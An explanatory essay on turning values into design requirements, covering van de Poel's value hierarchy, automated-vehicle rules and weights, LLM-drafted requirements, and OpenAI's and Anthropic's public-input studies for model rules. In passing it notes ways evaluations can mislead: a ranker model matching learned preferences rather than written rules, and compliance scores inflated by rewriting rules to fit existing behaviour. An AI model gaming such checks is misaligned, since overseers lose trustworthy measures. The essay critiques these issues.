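In *Design for values*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024) recommends using the value hierarchy for this, a tool he introduced in 2013. It is a diagram with three basic levels. Values at the top are general statements of what is morally desirable. Norms in the middle describe what it means to pursue or respect a value in a particular context. Design requirements at the bottom are specific enough to guide the design.

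The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports his example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. These are easy to check with a tape measure. But 450 square centimetres is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, so a requirement can be precise and still do little for the value it is meant to serve.

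Moving down the hierarchy is called specification. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) points out that specification isn't deduction, because the same value may need different norms in different contexts and people can reasonably dispute each step. Moving up means asking what a requirement is for. The paper, following van de Poel, lists four possible answers: the lower item may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle to it.

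Before specifying a value, designers have to choose a conception of it. Van de Poel shows this with privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as it can. If it means control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what and can later change their minds. If it means that information should flow only where people find it fitting, such as to a doctor but not an employer, the designers must establish those norms before they build anything. The institute's write-up argues that conceptions should have their own level in the diagram. This seems right, because a team that doesn't choose a conception deliberately will still build one into the design.

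Stakeholders can also draw separate hierarchies and compare them to find where they disagree. Supporters of public transport and of private cars have different values at the top, but both hierarchies include a requirement to leave 1.5 metres when passing cyclists. Van de Poel calls this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus, after Rawls. An engineer can build the passing distance into either kind of vehicle while the two groups still disagree about ownership.

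### Where the hierarchy fits in the design cycle

Value hierarchies are among the methods associated with Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington originated. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) adapts the approach to AI as a cycle of four phases. Designers analyse the context, identify the relevant values, formulate requirements, and then build and test prototypes, returning to earlier phases when they discover problems. A cooperative model supplies much of the material for the first two phases, because it lists the parties and what they may expect from one another. Designers then use the value hierarchy in the third phase to turn the values into requirements.

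Umbrello and van de Poel distinguish values that a design should promote from values that it should respect. Promoted values, which they take from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, usually become criteria to meet as far as possible. Respected values, such as autonomy and the prevention of harm, usually become constraints that every acceptable design must satisfy. A transport service might aim for the shortest waits its budget allows, but shorter waits would never justify passing a cyclist at 80 centimetres.

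AI systems that learn make the fourth phase much longer. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine software that selects tax returns for inspection. Its designers can exclude ethnicity and also postcodes, which may stand in for it. The software may still learn a biased pattern that nobody intended and that is hard to detect by inspection. They therefore want designers to monitor the system throughout its life and redesign it when necessary.

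Some problems appear only when people react to a system. In April 2020, Germany's public health institute asked people to share health data from their phones and smartwatches through an app, to help track the spread of COVID-19. Developers can test in a laboratory whether such an app conceals users' names, but not whether employers will start requiring it, which would make a voluntary app compulsory in practice. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend a series of increasingly large trials, like those used to test new drugs.

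### One branch of the public transport model

The value at the top of this branch is independent travel for people of any income. "Independent" could mean without asking relatives for a lift, or without any human help. A designer who used the second meaning might remove the staff who help a blind passenger find a seat. The example uses the first, so the service can employ helpers.

The norm on access is that low pay or a poor neighbourhood should not stop anyone from making everyday trips. Three requirements follow, and all their numbers are invented.

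| Requirement | Test | How it serves the norm |
|---|---|---|
| In every district, a vehicle arrives within 12 minutes for at least 90% of requests between 5 a.m. and midnight | Check the dispatch records each month, district by district | Contributes to it |
| Forty trips a month cost at most 4% of a full-time minimum wage | Recalculate whenever the fares or the wage change | Removes an obstacle |
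| People can book and pay without a smartphone or a bank account | Ask 50 residents who lack one or both to book a trip. At least 45 must succeed within five minutes, without help | Makes access possible |

If the minimum wage is 1,600 euros a month, the second requirement limits the cost of 40 trips to 64 euros, or 1.60 euros each. The third requirement applies partly to an organisation, which may need someone to answer the phone. Aizenberg and van den Hoven stress that requirements can be social as well as technical.

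The words "in every district" matter because a citywide target can hide the failure that the norm is meant to prevent. Suppose ten districts make the same number of requests, and vehicles arrive on time for 96% of requests in nine of them but only 50% in the poorest. The city as a whole reaches 91.4%, which meets a citywide target of 90%. Dispatch software that learns to reduce the average wait could produce this pattern without anyone intending it, by keeping vehicles where requests are densest.

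If exactly 45 of the 50 residents succeed in the booking test, the true success rate among everyone without a smartphone or a bank account could still be slightly below 80%. A larger trial would give a more precise estimate. The testers also need to recruit people who find booking hard, not just those who answer an advertisement.

This branch can conflict with another part of the same model, the aim of reducing the environmental burden of traffic. Sending empty vehicles to outlying districts uses energy. Van de Poel describes four ways to handle a conflict between values, and each is possible here:

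- The operator could put energy and waiting time on a common scale and look for the best total.
- It could set a minimum standard for each, for example by keeping the 12 minutes and capping the distance that vehicles drive empty.
- It could specify access differently, by guaranteeing arrival at a booked time instead of a short wait after a request.
- It could look for a new design, such as small charging stations in the outlying districts where vehicles can wait.

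The third option is attractive if residents mostly travel to work at fixed hours. It would be worse for someone who has to collect a sick child from school, so the operator should ask residents before choosing it.

No one's moral judgment supports the 12-minute threshold yet. Researchers could collect moral judgments by giving people vignettes in which a poor district waits 12, 20 or 30 minutes while a rich one waits five, and asking them at what point the city begins to do wrong. This would give the threshold the same kind of support as the rest of the model.

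### Numerical settings

Designers can express a requirement as a number that the software uses to compare possible actions. In *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, Cecchini and Dubljević (2025) identify three components of moral judgment in traffic: driving style, compliance with traffic rules and the distribution of risk. These adapt the agent, deed and consequences of the ADC model to automated vehicles, and they suggest distinct ethical settings for each. Driving style is a sensible replacement for the agent's character, since a car can drive aggressively without having a personality.

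The simplest way to combine the settings would be a weighted sum:

score = (weight₁ × style) + (weight₂ × compliance) + (weight₃ × risk distribution)

The formula is easy to inspect, but it ignores interactions between the components. Suppose people rate a car's behaviour at a stop sign from 1 to 10, with the following invented results:

| | Drives through | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt style | 2 | 4 |
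| Smooth style | 3 | 8 |

Stopping adds two points when the car drives abruptly and five when it drives smoothly, so no single weight for compliance fits both cases. The best-fitting sum starts from 1.25, adds 2.5 for smoothness and adds 3.5 for stopping. It gives 7.25 to stopping smoothly and 3.75 to driving through smoothly.

This error can change what the car does. Suppose the software also subtracts four points for the delay that stopping causes. Under the fitted sum, the smooth stop then scores 3.25, so the car drives through the sign. With people's actual ratings, the smooth stop would score 4 and driving through 3, so the car would stop.

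An engineer can repair the formula with a term that counts only when both components are good:

score = 2 + style + (2 × compliance) + (3 × style × compliance)

With each component set to 1 if good and 0 if bad, the formula reproduces all four ratings. Three components form three such pairs and one combination of all three, so the designer has four more numbers to estimate. Evidence that such interactions exist is still limited, because the one that Pflanzer and colleagues found between agent and deed comes from a single story.

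A sum also allows good conduct in one respect to make up for bad conduct in another. With some weights, a very smooth ride could offset endangering a cyclist. Designers can prevent this by treating respected values as constraints and using the sum only to choose among the actions that satisfy them.

The weights encode moral commitments. An engineer who doubles the weight on outcomes makes the car's decisions more consequentialist, whether or not she thinks of it that way.

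Even a formula for risk alone requires a moral judgment about how much weight to give each injury. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* defines the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm. The car calculates this risk for every path it could take. If a shattered pelvis counts as 50 points of harm and a bruise as 5, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the first and a one-in-a-hundred chance of the second are equal risks, at 0.05. A cyclist might much prefer the higher chance of a bruise. The formula can reflect her preference if someone raises the figure for serious injuries, but engineering doesn't determine what that figure should be.

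### Rules with exceptions

Rules are easier than weights for passengers, lawyers and cyclists to read. The SLEEC method, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, gives rules a fixed structure. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a response and often a time limit. Exceptions follow the word "unless" and can specify a different response.

Two such rules for an automated bus might read:

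- **Boarding:** When a wheelchair user asks to board, the bus lowers its ramp within 20 seconds, *unless* something blocks the kerb, in which case it moves to the nearest clear kerb and lowers the ramp there.
- **Ambulance:** When an ambulance with its siren on approaches from behind, the bus clears the lane within 10 seconds.

Each rule is reasonable on its own, but they conflict if a wheelchair user asks to board just as an ambulance approaches. Clearing the lane takes the bus 10 seconds, returning to the stop takes 15 and lowering the ramp takes another 10. The total of 35 seconds is longer than the boarding rule allows. Raising the limit to 40 seconds would remove the conflict.

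Changing the limit doesn't help if the passenger is already on the ramp, because driving off could injure her. The ambulance rule needs an exception, perhaps "unless someone is on the ramp, in which case the bus warns the ambulance and leaves as soon as she is safe". This exception puts the passenger's safety ahead of a possible delay to the patient. That is probably the right choice, but it is a moral judgment, so it belongs in the value hierarchy along with the reason for it.

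Software can search for such problems before anyone builds the bus. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems*, describe a tool by Feng and colleagues that checks rules written by stakeholders. A language model works out how the terms in the rules relate, for example that two conditions exclude each other. A logical analysis can then find conflicts, redundant rules, and sets of rules that are too restrictive or insufficient. A set that never lets the bus leave a busy stop would be too restrictive. The tool can show that the ambulance and boarding rules conflict, but it can't determine who should wait.

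Rules make a vehicle's behaviour more predictable and may help to settle who is liable after a crash. But *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* also reports the familiar drawbacks that rules are hard to specify and that conflicting duties can bring a vehicle to a standstill. *Response*, a reply to a commentary on virtual reality driving dilemmas, adds that circumstances on the road vary continuously, so any system of fixed categories will miss some combinations, draw arbitrary boundaries or grow too large for anyone to understand.

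The reply suggests starting from a numerical model of people's choices and imposing rules on it, for instance by deleting a factor that the law forbids the car to consider. This seems the better approach for driving, because rules can forbid passing too closely or blocking an ambulance, while the model can guide the many small choices of speed and position that nobody would want to write rules for.

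### Written principles for a language model

Developers of chat assistants can write principles in ordinary prose, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, and train a model to follow them. Unlike weights or triggers, this approach suits a system that answers open questions. For example, the operator of the automated buses might give its trip-planning assistant this principle: "Tell riders about the cheapest way to make their trip, even if another would earn us more, because many of them depend on this service and have little money."

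A principle like this can cover cases that nobody foresaw. If a rider with chest pain asks how to get to hospital, a good assistant will tell her to call an ambulance and leave out the cheapest fare. The reason given in the second half of the principle helps, because it shows that the aim is to look after riders rather than recite prices. But an assistant with the freedom to interpret the principle could also make mistakes, such as guessing from a rider's address that he is poor and showing him only the slow routes.

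Testing a principle takes many examples. The operator could write 200 conversations, including some in which the rider hints at money trouble without asking about prices. Two people could then independently check whether each reply mentions the cheapest suitable trip. If they often disagree, the principle is probably unclear. The operator could also send the same request with addresses in rich and poor districts and compare the replies.

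Vague wording matters more when a machine acts on it directly. Damian, Ghimire and colleagues (2025), in *REConnect*, warn that when developers use requirements as prompts for generating software, unclear or conflicting requirements can spread quickly into later work. A programmer who doesn't understand "treat riders fairly" can ask what it means, but a model may generate software without asking.

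### Letting language models draft the requirements

Writing requirements with stakeholders is slow, so Yamani and her co-authors tested whether language models could produce a first draft. Their system assigns four roles to copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer ones. A "requirements engineer" writes a draft from a short description of the product, and a "quality inspector" criticises its wording. An "ethics advocate" then looks for problems with transparency, fairness and data, and a "documentation assistant" outputs the result. The researchers allowed at most two rounds of criticism because the critics tended to keep finding minor faults.

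They tried it on two products, one that detects fake reviews written in Arabic and one that translates short videos of Saudi Sign Language into text. For each product, they interviewed a researcher who had worked on it. The interviews lasted 30 to 35 minutes and used a deck of cards about AI ethics. They also gave the task to the same model in a single prompt, without the four roles.

| Product | Requirements from the interview | Recovered by the four roles | Recovered by the single prompt |
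|---|---|---|---|
| Fake review detection | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Sign language translation | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 21 | 14 | 14 |

The paper concludes that the four roles did better, with a recall of 81% against 75%. But those figures include a requirement from the interviews more than once if several generated statements matched it. If each requirement is counted once, both methods have a recall of 14 out of 21, or 67%.

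The four roles did add more requirements overall. For sign language, they produced 12 relevant requirements that appeared in neither the interview nor the other method's draft, such as an incident response plan, while the single prompt produced one. For fake reviews, each method produced four. The four roles' drafts also tended to be easier to test. For example, they specified an encryption standard where the single prompt's draft required only encryption.

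The drafts from both methods omitted three requirements: that everyone who helped create the sign language data sign a consent form, that the system log its mistranslations, and that expressions with different meanings in different Arabic dialects be ignored. The four roles also omitted a requirement to tell users that their videos would go to the cloud for processing. Some of these gaps concern local knowledge, but consent is a standard topic in research ethics, so a team can't assume that a draft covers the basics.

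The output also varied between attempts. In one run, the single prompt produced a requirement for training videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs, which could matter a lot for a system that reads gestures and faces in Saudi Arabia. This requirement did not reliably reappear when the researchers repeated the prompt, and the four roles did not produce it in the run they analysed. The researchers analysed only one run per product, so another run might have raised or lowered the totals.

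A more basic limit of the comparison is that the people interviewed were developers, not deaf users or shoppers. Even a perfect score would have shown only that a model can anticipate what developers think of in half an hour. Damian and her colleagues worry that automated methods will distance requirements from the communities that depend on the software. Their alternative, based on 26 projects in Nepal and Canada, starts with building trust and has users help create the product. They don't test it against automated drafting, which takes far less time. A reasonable compromise is to ask stakeholders for their own list first, then use an automated draft as a list of things to discuss with them.

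The system of Yamani and her colleagues sometimes leaves a blank for people to fill in, such as a limit of "Z%" on differences between groups. This usefully leaves room for human judgment, but the researchers didn't tell the models when to leave a blank. Elsewhere, the models in the four roles chose numbers themselves. For example, they allowed 72 hours to answer an appeal about a wrongly flagged review, during which a small seller might lose most of a holiday weekend's trade.

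### How requirements go wrong

Suppose the bus operator meets the 12-minute target for a year, yet people in the poorest district make fewer trips than before. Perhaps the software rejects requests at busy times and records waiting times only for the requests it accepts. The operator is then pursuing short waiting times instead of the access they were meant to measure. When this happens, the figures usually improve but the people they concern notice no improvement. A participant at van de Poel's lecture warned that what is easy to measure isn't necessarily what is valuable. The operator could guard against this by also asking residents which trips they gave up in the past month, and why.

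Replacing a human worker makes the problem more likely, because much of what the worker did may never have been in a job description. Aizenberg and van den Hoven give the example of lifting a patient out of bed. A robot can do this at a safe angle and speed, but a nurse who does it also builds a relationship that makes the patient more honest about symptoms. Likewise, a good bus driver waits until an old man has sat down before pulling away, but an automated bus may leave sooner to meet a target for waiting times.

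Teams can also forget why a requirement exists. For example, the booking requirement might originally have said "riders can pay in cash", and a later team might abolish cash because few riders use it. If the team knows that cash was there for people without bank accounts, it can sell prepaid cards in shops instead. Otherwise, those riders lose the service and nobody on the team notices. One warning sign is that the engineers can recite a requirement but can't say whom it protects. Another is a growing list of exceptions with nothing in common.

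The recorded reason matters most when something unforeseen happens. Engineers already define an operational design domain for automated vehicles, the conditions in which the vehicle can drive safely. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose a moral version that also covers where the vehicle ought to operate. A bus might be able to drive through a street market at walking pace without hitting anyone, even though it ought not to be there. They also require that at least one person who designs or works with the system understands both its abilities and its moral effects. That person can decide whether the bus should enter the market only if the hierarchy records why the bus was allowed on the street.

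The hardest failure to notice is a moral decision that looks technical. Suppose a service is required to get a vehicle to 90% of requests within 12 minutes, and wheelchair users make 2% of the requests. Every one of them could wait an hour and the service could still meet the requirement. An engineer may have chosen 90% because other operators use it, without deciding that these passengers could be the exception. If nobody can name a judgment, a law or a vote behind a number, someone has probably settled a moral question this way.

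Separating the facts from the choice makes it easier to return the choice to stakeholders. Suppose measurements show that a one-metre gap is enough for 95% of cyclists' swerves, and the 1.5-metre gap for 99.9%. Engineers should supply those percentages, but cyclists and passengers should decide whether a car may leave too little room for one swerve in twenty.

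## From public judgments to model rules at two laboratories

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, have each asked about 1,000 members of the public how a chat assistant should behave and used their responses to write rules. OpenAI showed people specific assistant answers and inferred rules from the ones they liked. Anthropic had people vote on proposed rules, then trained a model on the most widely supported ones.

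OpenAI's study was about the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. Each rule has a level of authority. A user can override a guideline without mentioning it. For instance, asking the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate sets aside the guideline against swearing. No user or developer can override a rule at the top level, now called "root". OpenAI warns in *Collective alignment* (2025) that the higher a rule's level, the less likely the company is to change it in response to public input.

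### Ranking four answers

The researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. In one prompt, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* (a copy of OpenAI's post), the user requests a steamy novella about honeymooners on Santorini and permits explicit language.

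Participants saw four answers to each prompt: one from GPT-4o and three that the researchers generated to cover a range of realistic opinions about how to respond. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added criteria of their own.

This format suits people who can't put their judgments into words. Someone who can't define acceptable erotica can still tell which of four novellas goes too far. But participants could react only to the situations OpenAI had selected.

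Participants also ranked the answers by their own preference, which may differ from what they think is right, as it did for people who approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers but wouldn't buy one. A participant might enjoy the explicit novella and still think that an assistant used by teenagers shouldn't write it. Her ranking wouldn't show this, though her explanation might. OpenAI could have collected moral judgments by asking which answer the assistant should give to anyone who sends that prompt.

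### What 80% agreement shows

To compare people's rankings with the Spec, the researchers built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem before answering) instructed to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

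How impressive 80% agreement is depends partly on how one counts it. With four answers per prompt, a random ranking would score 50% if agreement means putting the two answers in a pair in the same order, but only 25% if it means choosing the same favourite. By the first measure, 80% means that, on average, slightly more than one of the six pairs per prompt is in the opposite order.

It also depends on how much participants agreed with one another, because no single ranking can satisfy people who disagree. Suppose that in each pair, 80% of participants prefer the same answer. A ranker can then reach 80% agreement only by siding with the majority every time. But suppose the majority is 95% in each pair. If the ranker sides with the majority on a share *s* of the pairs, its agreement with participants is

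0.95*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*).

This equals 0.80 when *s* is about 0.83, so the ranker would contradict a nearly unanimous public on one pair in six. The same score could therefore mean that the Spec fits public opinion as well as any single set of rules could, or that it has a serious problem. OpenAI has published the data, so other researchers can check how much participants agreed when several ranked the same answers.

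A deeper problem is that the ranker's training had included data related to human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the Spec. The ranker may have agreed with people because it had learned what they like, and the written rules may have had little effect.

Researchers could test this by running the ranker without the Spec. If agreement dropped only from 80% to 78%, the Spec would account for two percentage points. They could also reverse one rule, such as the rule on political content, and see whether the rankings changed. If they didn't, the rankings would be poor evidence about whether people accept that rule.

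Vague rules give the ranker more room to interpret them. OpenAI gives the example of a statement that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. One reader might think this permits a one-sided speech, while another might expect the speech to mention opposing views. The 80% figure therefore measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI accepts that another model might interpret it differently.

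### Two ways of inferring a rule

OpenAI concentrated on the largest gaps between people and the ranker and tried two ways of turning them into proposed changes.

In the "human-first loop", a researcher reviewed participants' preferences as a whole and proposed new wording. For each proposal, a reasoning model then classified participants' written explanations as supporting it, contradicting it or not addressing it.

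In the "fully automated loop", a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes to the Spec. The ranker then reranked the answers under each draft, and the system selected the drafts that increased agreement with participants. One version examined large batches of conversations and another a single conversation at a time, but their proposals overlapped substantially.

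The researcher noticed things that the automated loop missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would value an assistant that detected indirect signs of suicidal intent. In a hypothetical example, a user asks for help finding a new home for his dog and closing his bank accounts. Participants might rank first an answer that gently asks how he is, and explain only that it was "more caring". A researcher can work out that the answer was responding to signs of suicidal intent. A model that looks for general patterns might detect only a preference for a warm tone, which would lead to a much less useful rule.

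The automated loop's scoring of proposals could make such mistakes more likely. If only one of 500 equally weighted prompts contains a hidden sign of danger, a rule that produces perfect agreement on that prompt can raise the average by at most 0.2 percentage points, and a trivial rule about answer length might raise it more. Developers could reduce this problem by giving more weight to prompts where a bad answer could cause serious harm.

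The automated loop's main advantage is scale. No researcher could read explanations from a million people, although a researcher could read all those about possible self-harm and a sample of the rest. OpenAI concedes that a process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy, because people find those parts harder to interpret.

### Adopted, deferred and refused

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing participants' preferences against safety policy, changes already under way and risks it couldn't detect from the data, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI distinguished clarifications, where people wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle, where they wanted something else.

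The best-documented change it adopted is a clarification about political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the old and new wording. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit anyone's characteristics for manipulation. Under the same condition, the new one allows political content for an unspecified or broad audience on any topic, explicitly including a specific politician, party or campaign.

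The new wording appears almost unchanged in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). In one example there, the assistant writes a persuasive speech for a candidate in an upcoming election. In another, it writes a paragraph condemning "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people as outdated and harmful. The second example fits the gap on pseudoscience, but OpenAI doesn't credit the study for it, so the connection is uncertain.

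Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to individuals, but OpenAI refused, citing the risk of large-scale individual targeting. In an example from the October Spec, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant should offer neutral information and general arguments for the other side, without tailoring its persuasion to him. This is sensible because, as OpenAI points out, anyone could otherwise get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. OpenAI's usage policies, as described in *Political campaigning restrictions*, also prohibit campaigns from using its tools to create individualised messages for distribution, even if a human reviews them first.

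A large share of participants supported letting consenting adults generate erotica. OpenAI agreed with the aim but deferred the change until it had done more work on safeguards. Under its October Spec, the assistant should still avoid erotica except in contexts such as science, news or art, so a request like the one about the honeymooners should produce a story without explicit detail. OpenAI mentioned no change to this rule in its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 Spec updates. Participants cannot easily tell a deferral with no deadline or stated condition from a refusal.

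### What OpenAI didn't ask participants

OpenAI admits that it never showed participants the final proposals. A participant's ranking supports the response she put first much more directly than it supports a general rule based on it. She may have put a persuasive speech first only because she dislikes refusals. If OpenAI turns her ranking into a rule that covers every party and campaign, she may object that she never meant to help a party she considers dangerous.

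Participants also judged answers without weighing one principle against another. For example, OpenAI says they assessed erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the assistant. A better survey could tell participants that an age check will let through one 15-year-old in 50, then ask whether they would still allow explicit stories. Varying that rate would show how much risk they consider acceptable.

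This gap may also partly explain the apparent conflict between the public and OpenAI over tailored persuasion. The company overruled participants because of risks it had not asked them to consider in the survey. If it had explained those risks and asked again, many might have agreed with the refusal.

### Voting on rules, then training a model

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. The two organisations wanted to find out whether the public could write a language model's "constitution", the list of principles that guides its training.

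According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organisers sought a sample of US adults that was roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. They invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" on Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions, where participants could vote on existing rules or add their own. The 1,094 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The average participant cast about 35 votes, and so voted on only a small fraction of the statements.

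Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote, and it found two groups here. To avoid a constitution that pleased only the larger one, the researchers looked for statements with support in both. Their measure multiplies the share of each group that agrees. Suppose one group contains 80% of participants and the other 20%, and they vote on two statements:

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Product |
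|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.36 |
| Statement B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Statement A ranks higher by a simple count, but B ranks higher by the product. Using the product protects the smaller group because both groups count equally, whatever their size.

The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them in the form that training required, so "The AI should be honest" would become "Choose the response that is most honest". About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

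Anthropic then used the constitution in its standard training method, Constitutional AI. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to the principles. Later, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices serve as feedback for further training. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's to compare the results.

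The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them as similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. Some questions in the bias test can't be answered from the information given. For example, a question might describe an old man and a young man and ask which of them is bad with computers. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and choosing the old man counts as bias. On contentious topics, the model trained on the public constitution also tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer.

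This is better evidence that public input can change how a model behaves than anything OpenAI has published. But it doesn't show which principles reduced the bias, because the constitutions differed in many ways. It also doesn't show whether participants would prefer the model trained on their rules, because nobody asked them to compare the two models' answers.

Voting on separate statements also doesn't require people to make trade-offs. Most people would vote for both honesty and kindness, but an assistant giving a nervous author feedback on a bad novel may have to prioritize one. OpenAI's concrete examples handle this better because participants have to choose between the two values when they compare a blunt review with a flattering one.

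### Public input since the studies

OpenAI's 2025 study followed smaller steps in the same direction. In February, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour, so the company evidently can ask people about rules directly. OpenAI said that early findings had led to some changes, though the pilots didn't yet reflect broad perspectives.

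OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute several improvements in the September 2025 Spec update to the collective alignment process. The notes on the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates don't mention it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company is still investing in collective alignment, but reports no new study. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Members of the public can comment but have no vote.

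Anthropic used at least one result of its experiment in a product. For Claude 3, released in March 2024, it added a principle to its constitution that encourages respect for disability rights, and credited the public input project. In January 2026, it published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for Claude's intended behaviour. Anthropic's staff wrote it with feedback from outside experts, which can identify weak arguments but can't show whether the public would accept the constitution.

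### Checks for a reviewer

To check whether a rule comes from public judgments, a reviewer can ask whether contributors recognise their views in it, whether it changes the model's behaviour on new cases, and whether the developer has explained its refusals.

| Check | OpenAI's study | Anthropic's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors recognise their judgment in the rule | Failed. Participants never saw the final proposals. | Partly passed. Participants voted on statements, which researchers then merged and reworded. |
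| The rule changes behaviour on cases not used to write it | Not shown. The study compared rankings, not models before and after a change. | Largely passed. Models trained on different constitutions behaved differently on separate tests, but nobody tested each rule. |
| The developer explains refusals | Largely passed. OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting tailored persuasion and deferring erotica, but no date for revisiting either. | Partly passed. Low support across groups explains why a statement failed, but nobody responded to the reasons behind it. |

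To check recognition, researchers could send each contributor the draft rule with a few of her own rankings and ask whether the rule captures what she meant. People often accept a position that someone attributes to them, as the Swedish experiment with reversed questionnaires showed, so half the contributors should receive a plausible but different rule. If 85% recognise the real rule, that is good evidence when only 30% recognise the decoy, but almost no evidence when 80% do. Moral Graph Elicitation comes closer to passing this check because its participants approved a written version of their own value, but it didn't use decoys.

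To check a rule on new cases, researchers should set some prompts aside before anyone writes the rule. Suppose a new rule raises agreement from 60% to 75% on the 200 prompts that inspired it, but only from 60% to 62% on another 200. The rule then mostly describes the original prompts. OpenAI's automated loop risks producing such rules because it selects proposals by how well they match the participants' rankings.

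Even a rule that passes this test may have no effect on the assistant, so developers also need to test the model. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. The company reports that its models have become more compliant over time, though it attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules.

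A compliance score can also rise without any change in behaviour if a developer rewrites a rule to match what its model already does. To find out whether the clarification about political content changed the model's behaviour, OpenAI would have to send the same requests for campaign speeches to a model before and after training on the new wording. It would also have to keep everything else the same, which is difficult in practice because the September update also renamed the top level of authority, added principles for systems that act on a user's behalf and changed how models refuse requests.

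Outside researchers can do some of this testing. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules. In its main results, the same model answered the prompts and judged whether the answers followed its developer's rules. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, scored 79% on average against OpenAI's rules but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% against Anthropic's. The two sets of rules differ, so these scores don't show that Claude behaved better. A model that misapplies a rule when it answers will probably misapply it again when it judges, so human reviewers should check a sample of the verdicts.

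A useful explanation of a refusal includes the risk, the reason a narrower rule wouldn't prevent it, and the evidence that would change the decision, so that contributors can dispute the reasoning. OpenAI's point about people who pretend to be the person they want to manipulate covers the first two fairly well. For erotica, the company could publish the maximum error rate it would accept from an age check before changing the rule. Participants could then dispute that number or hold the company to it.
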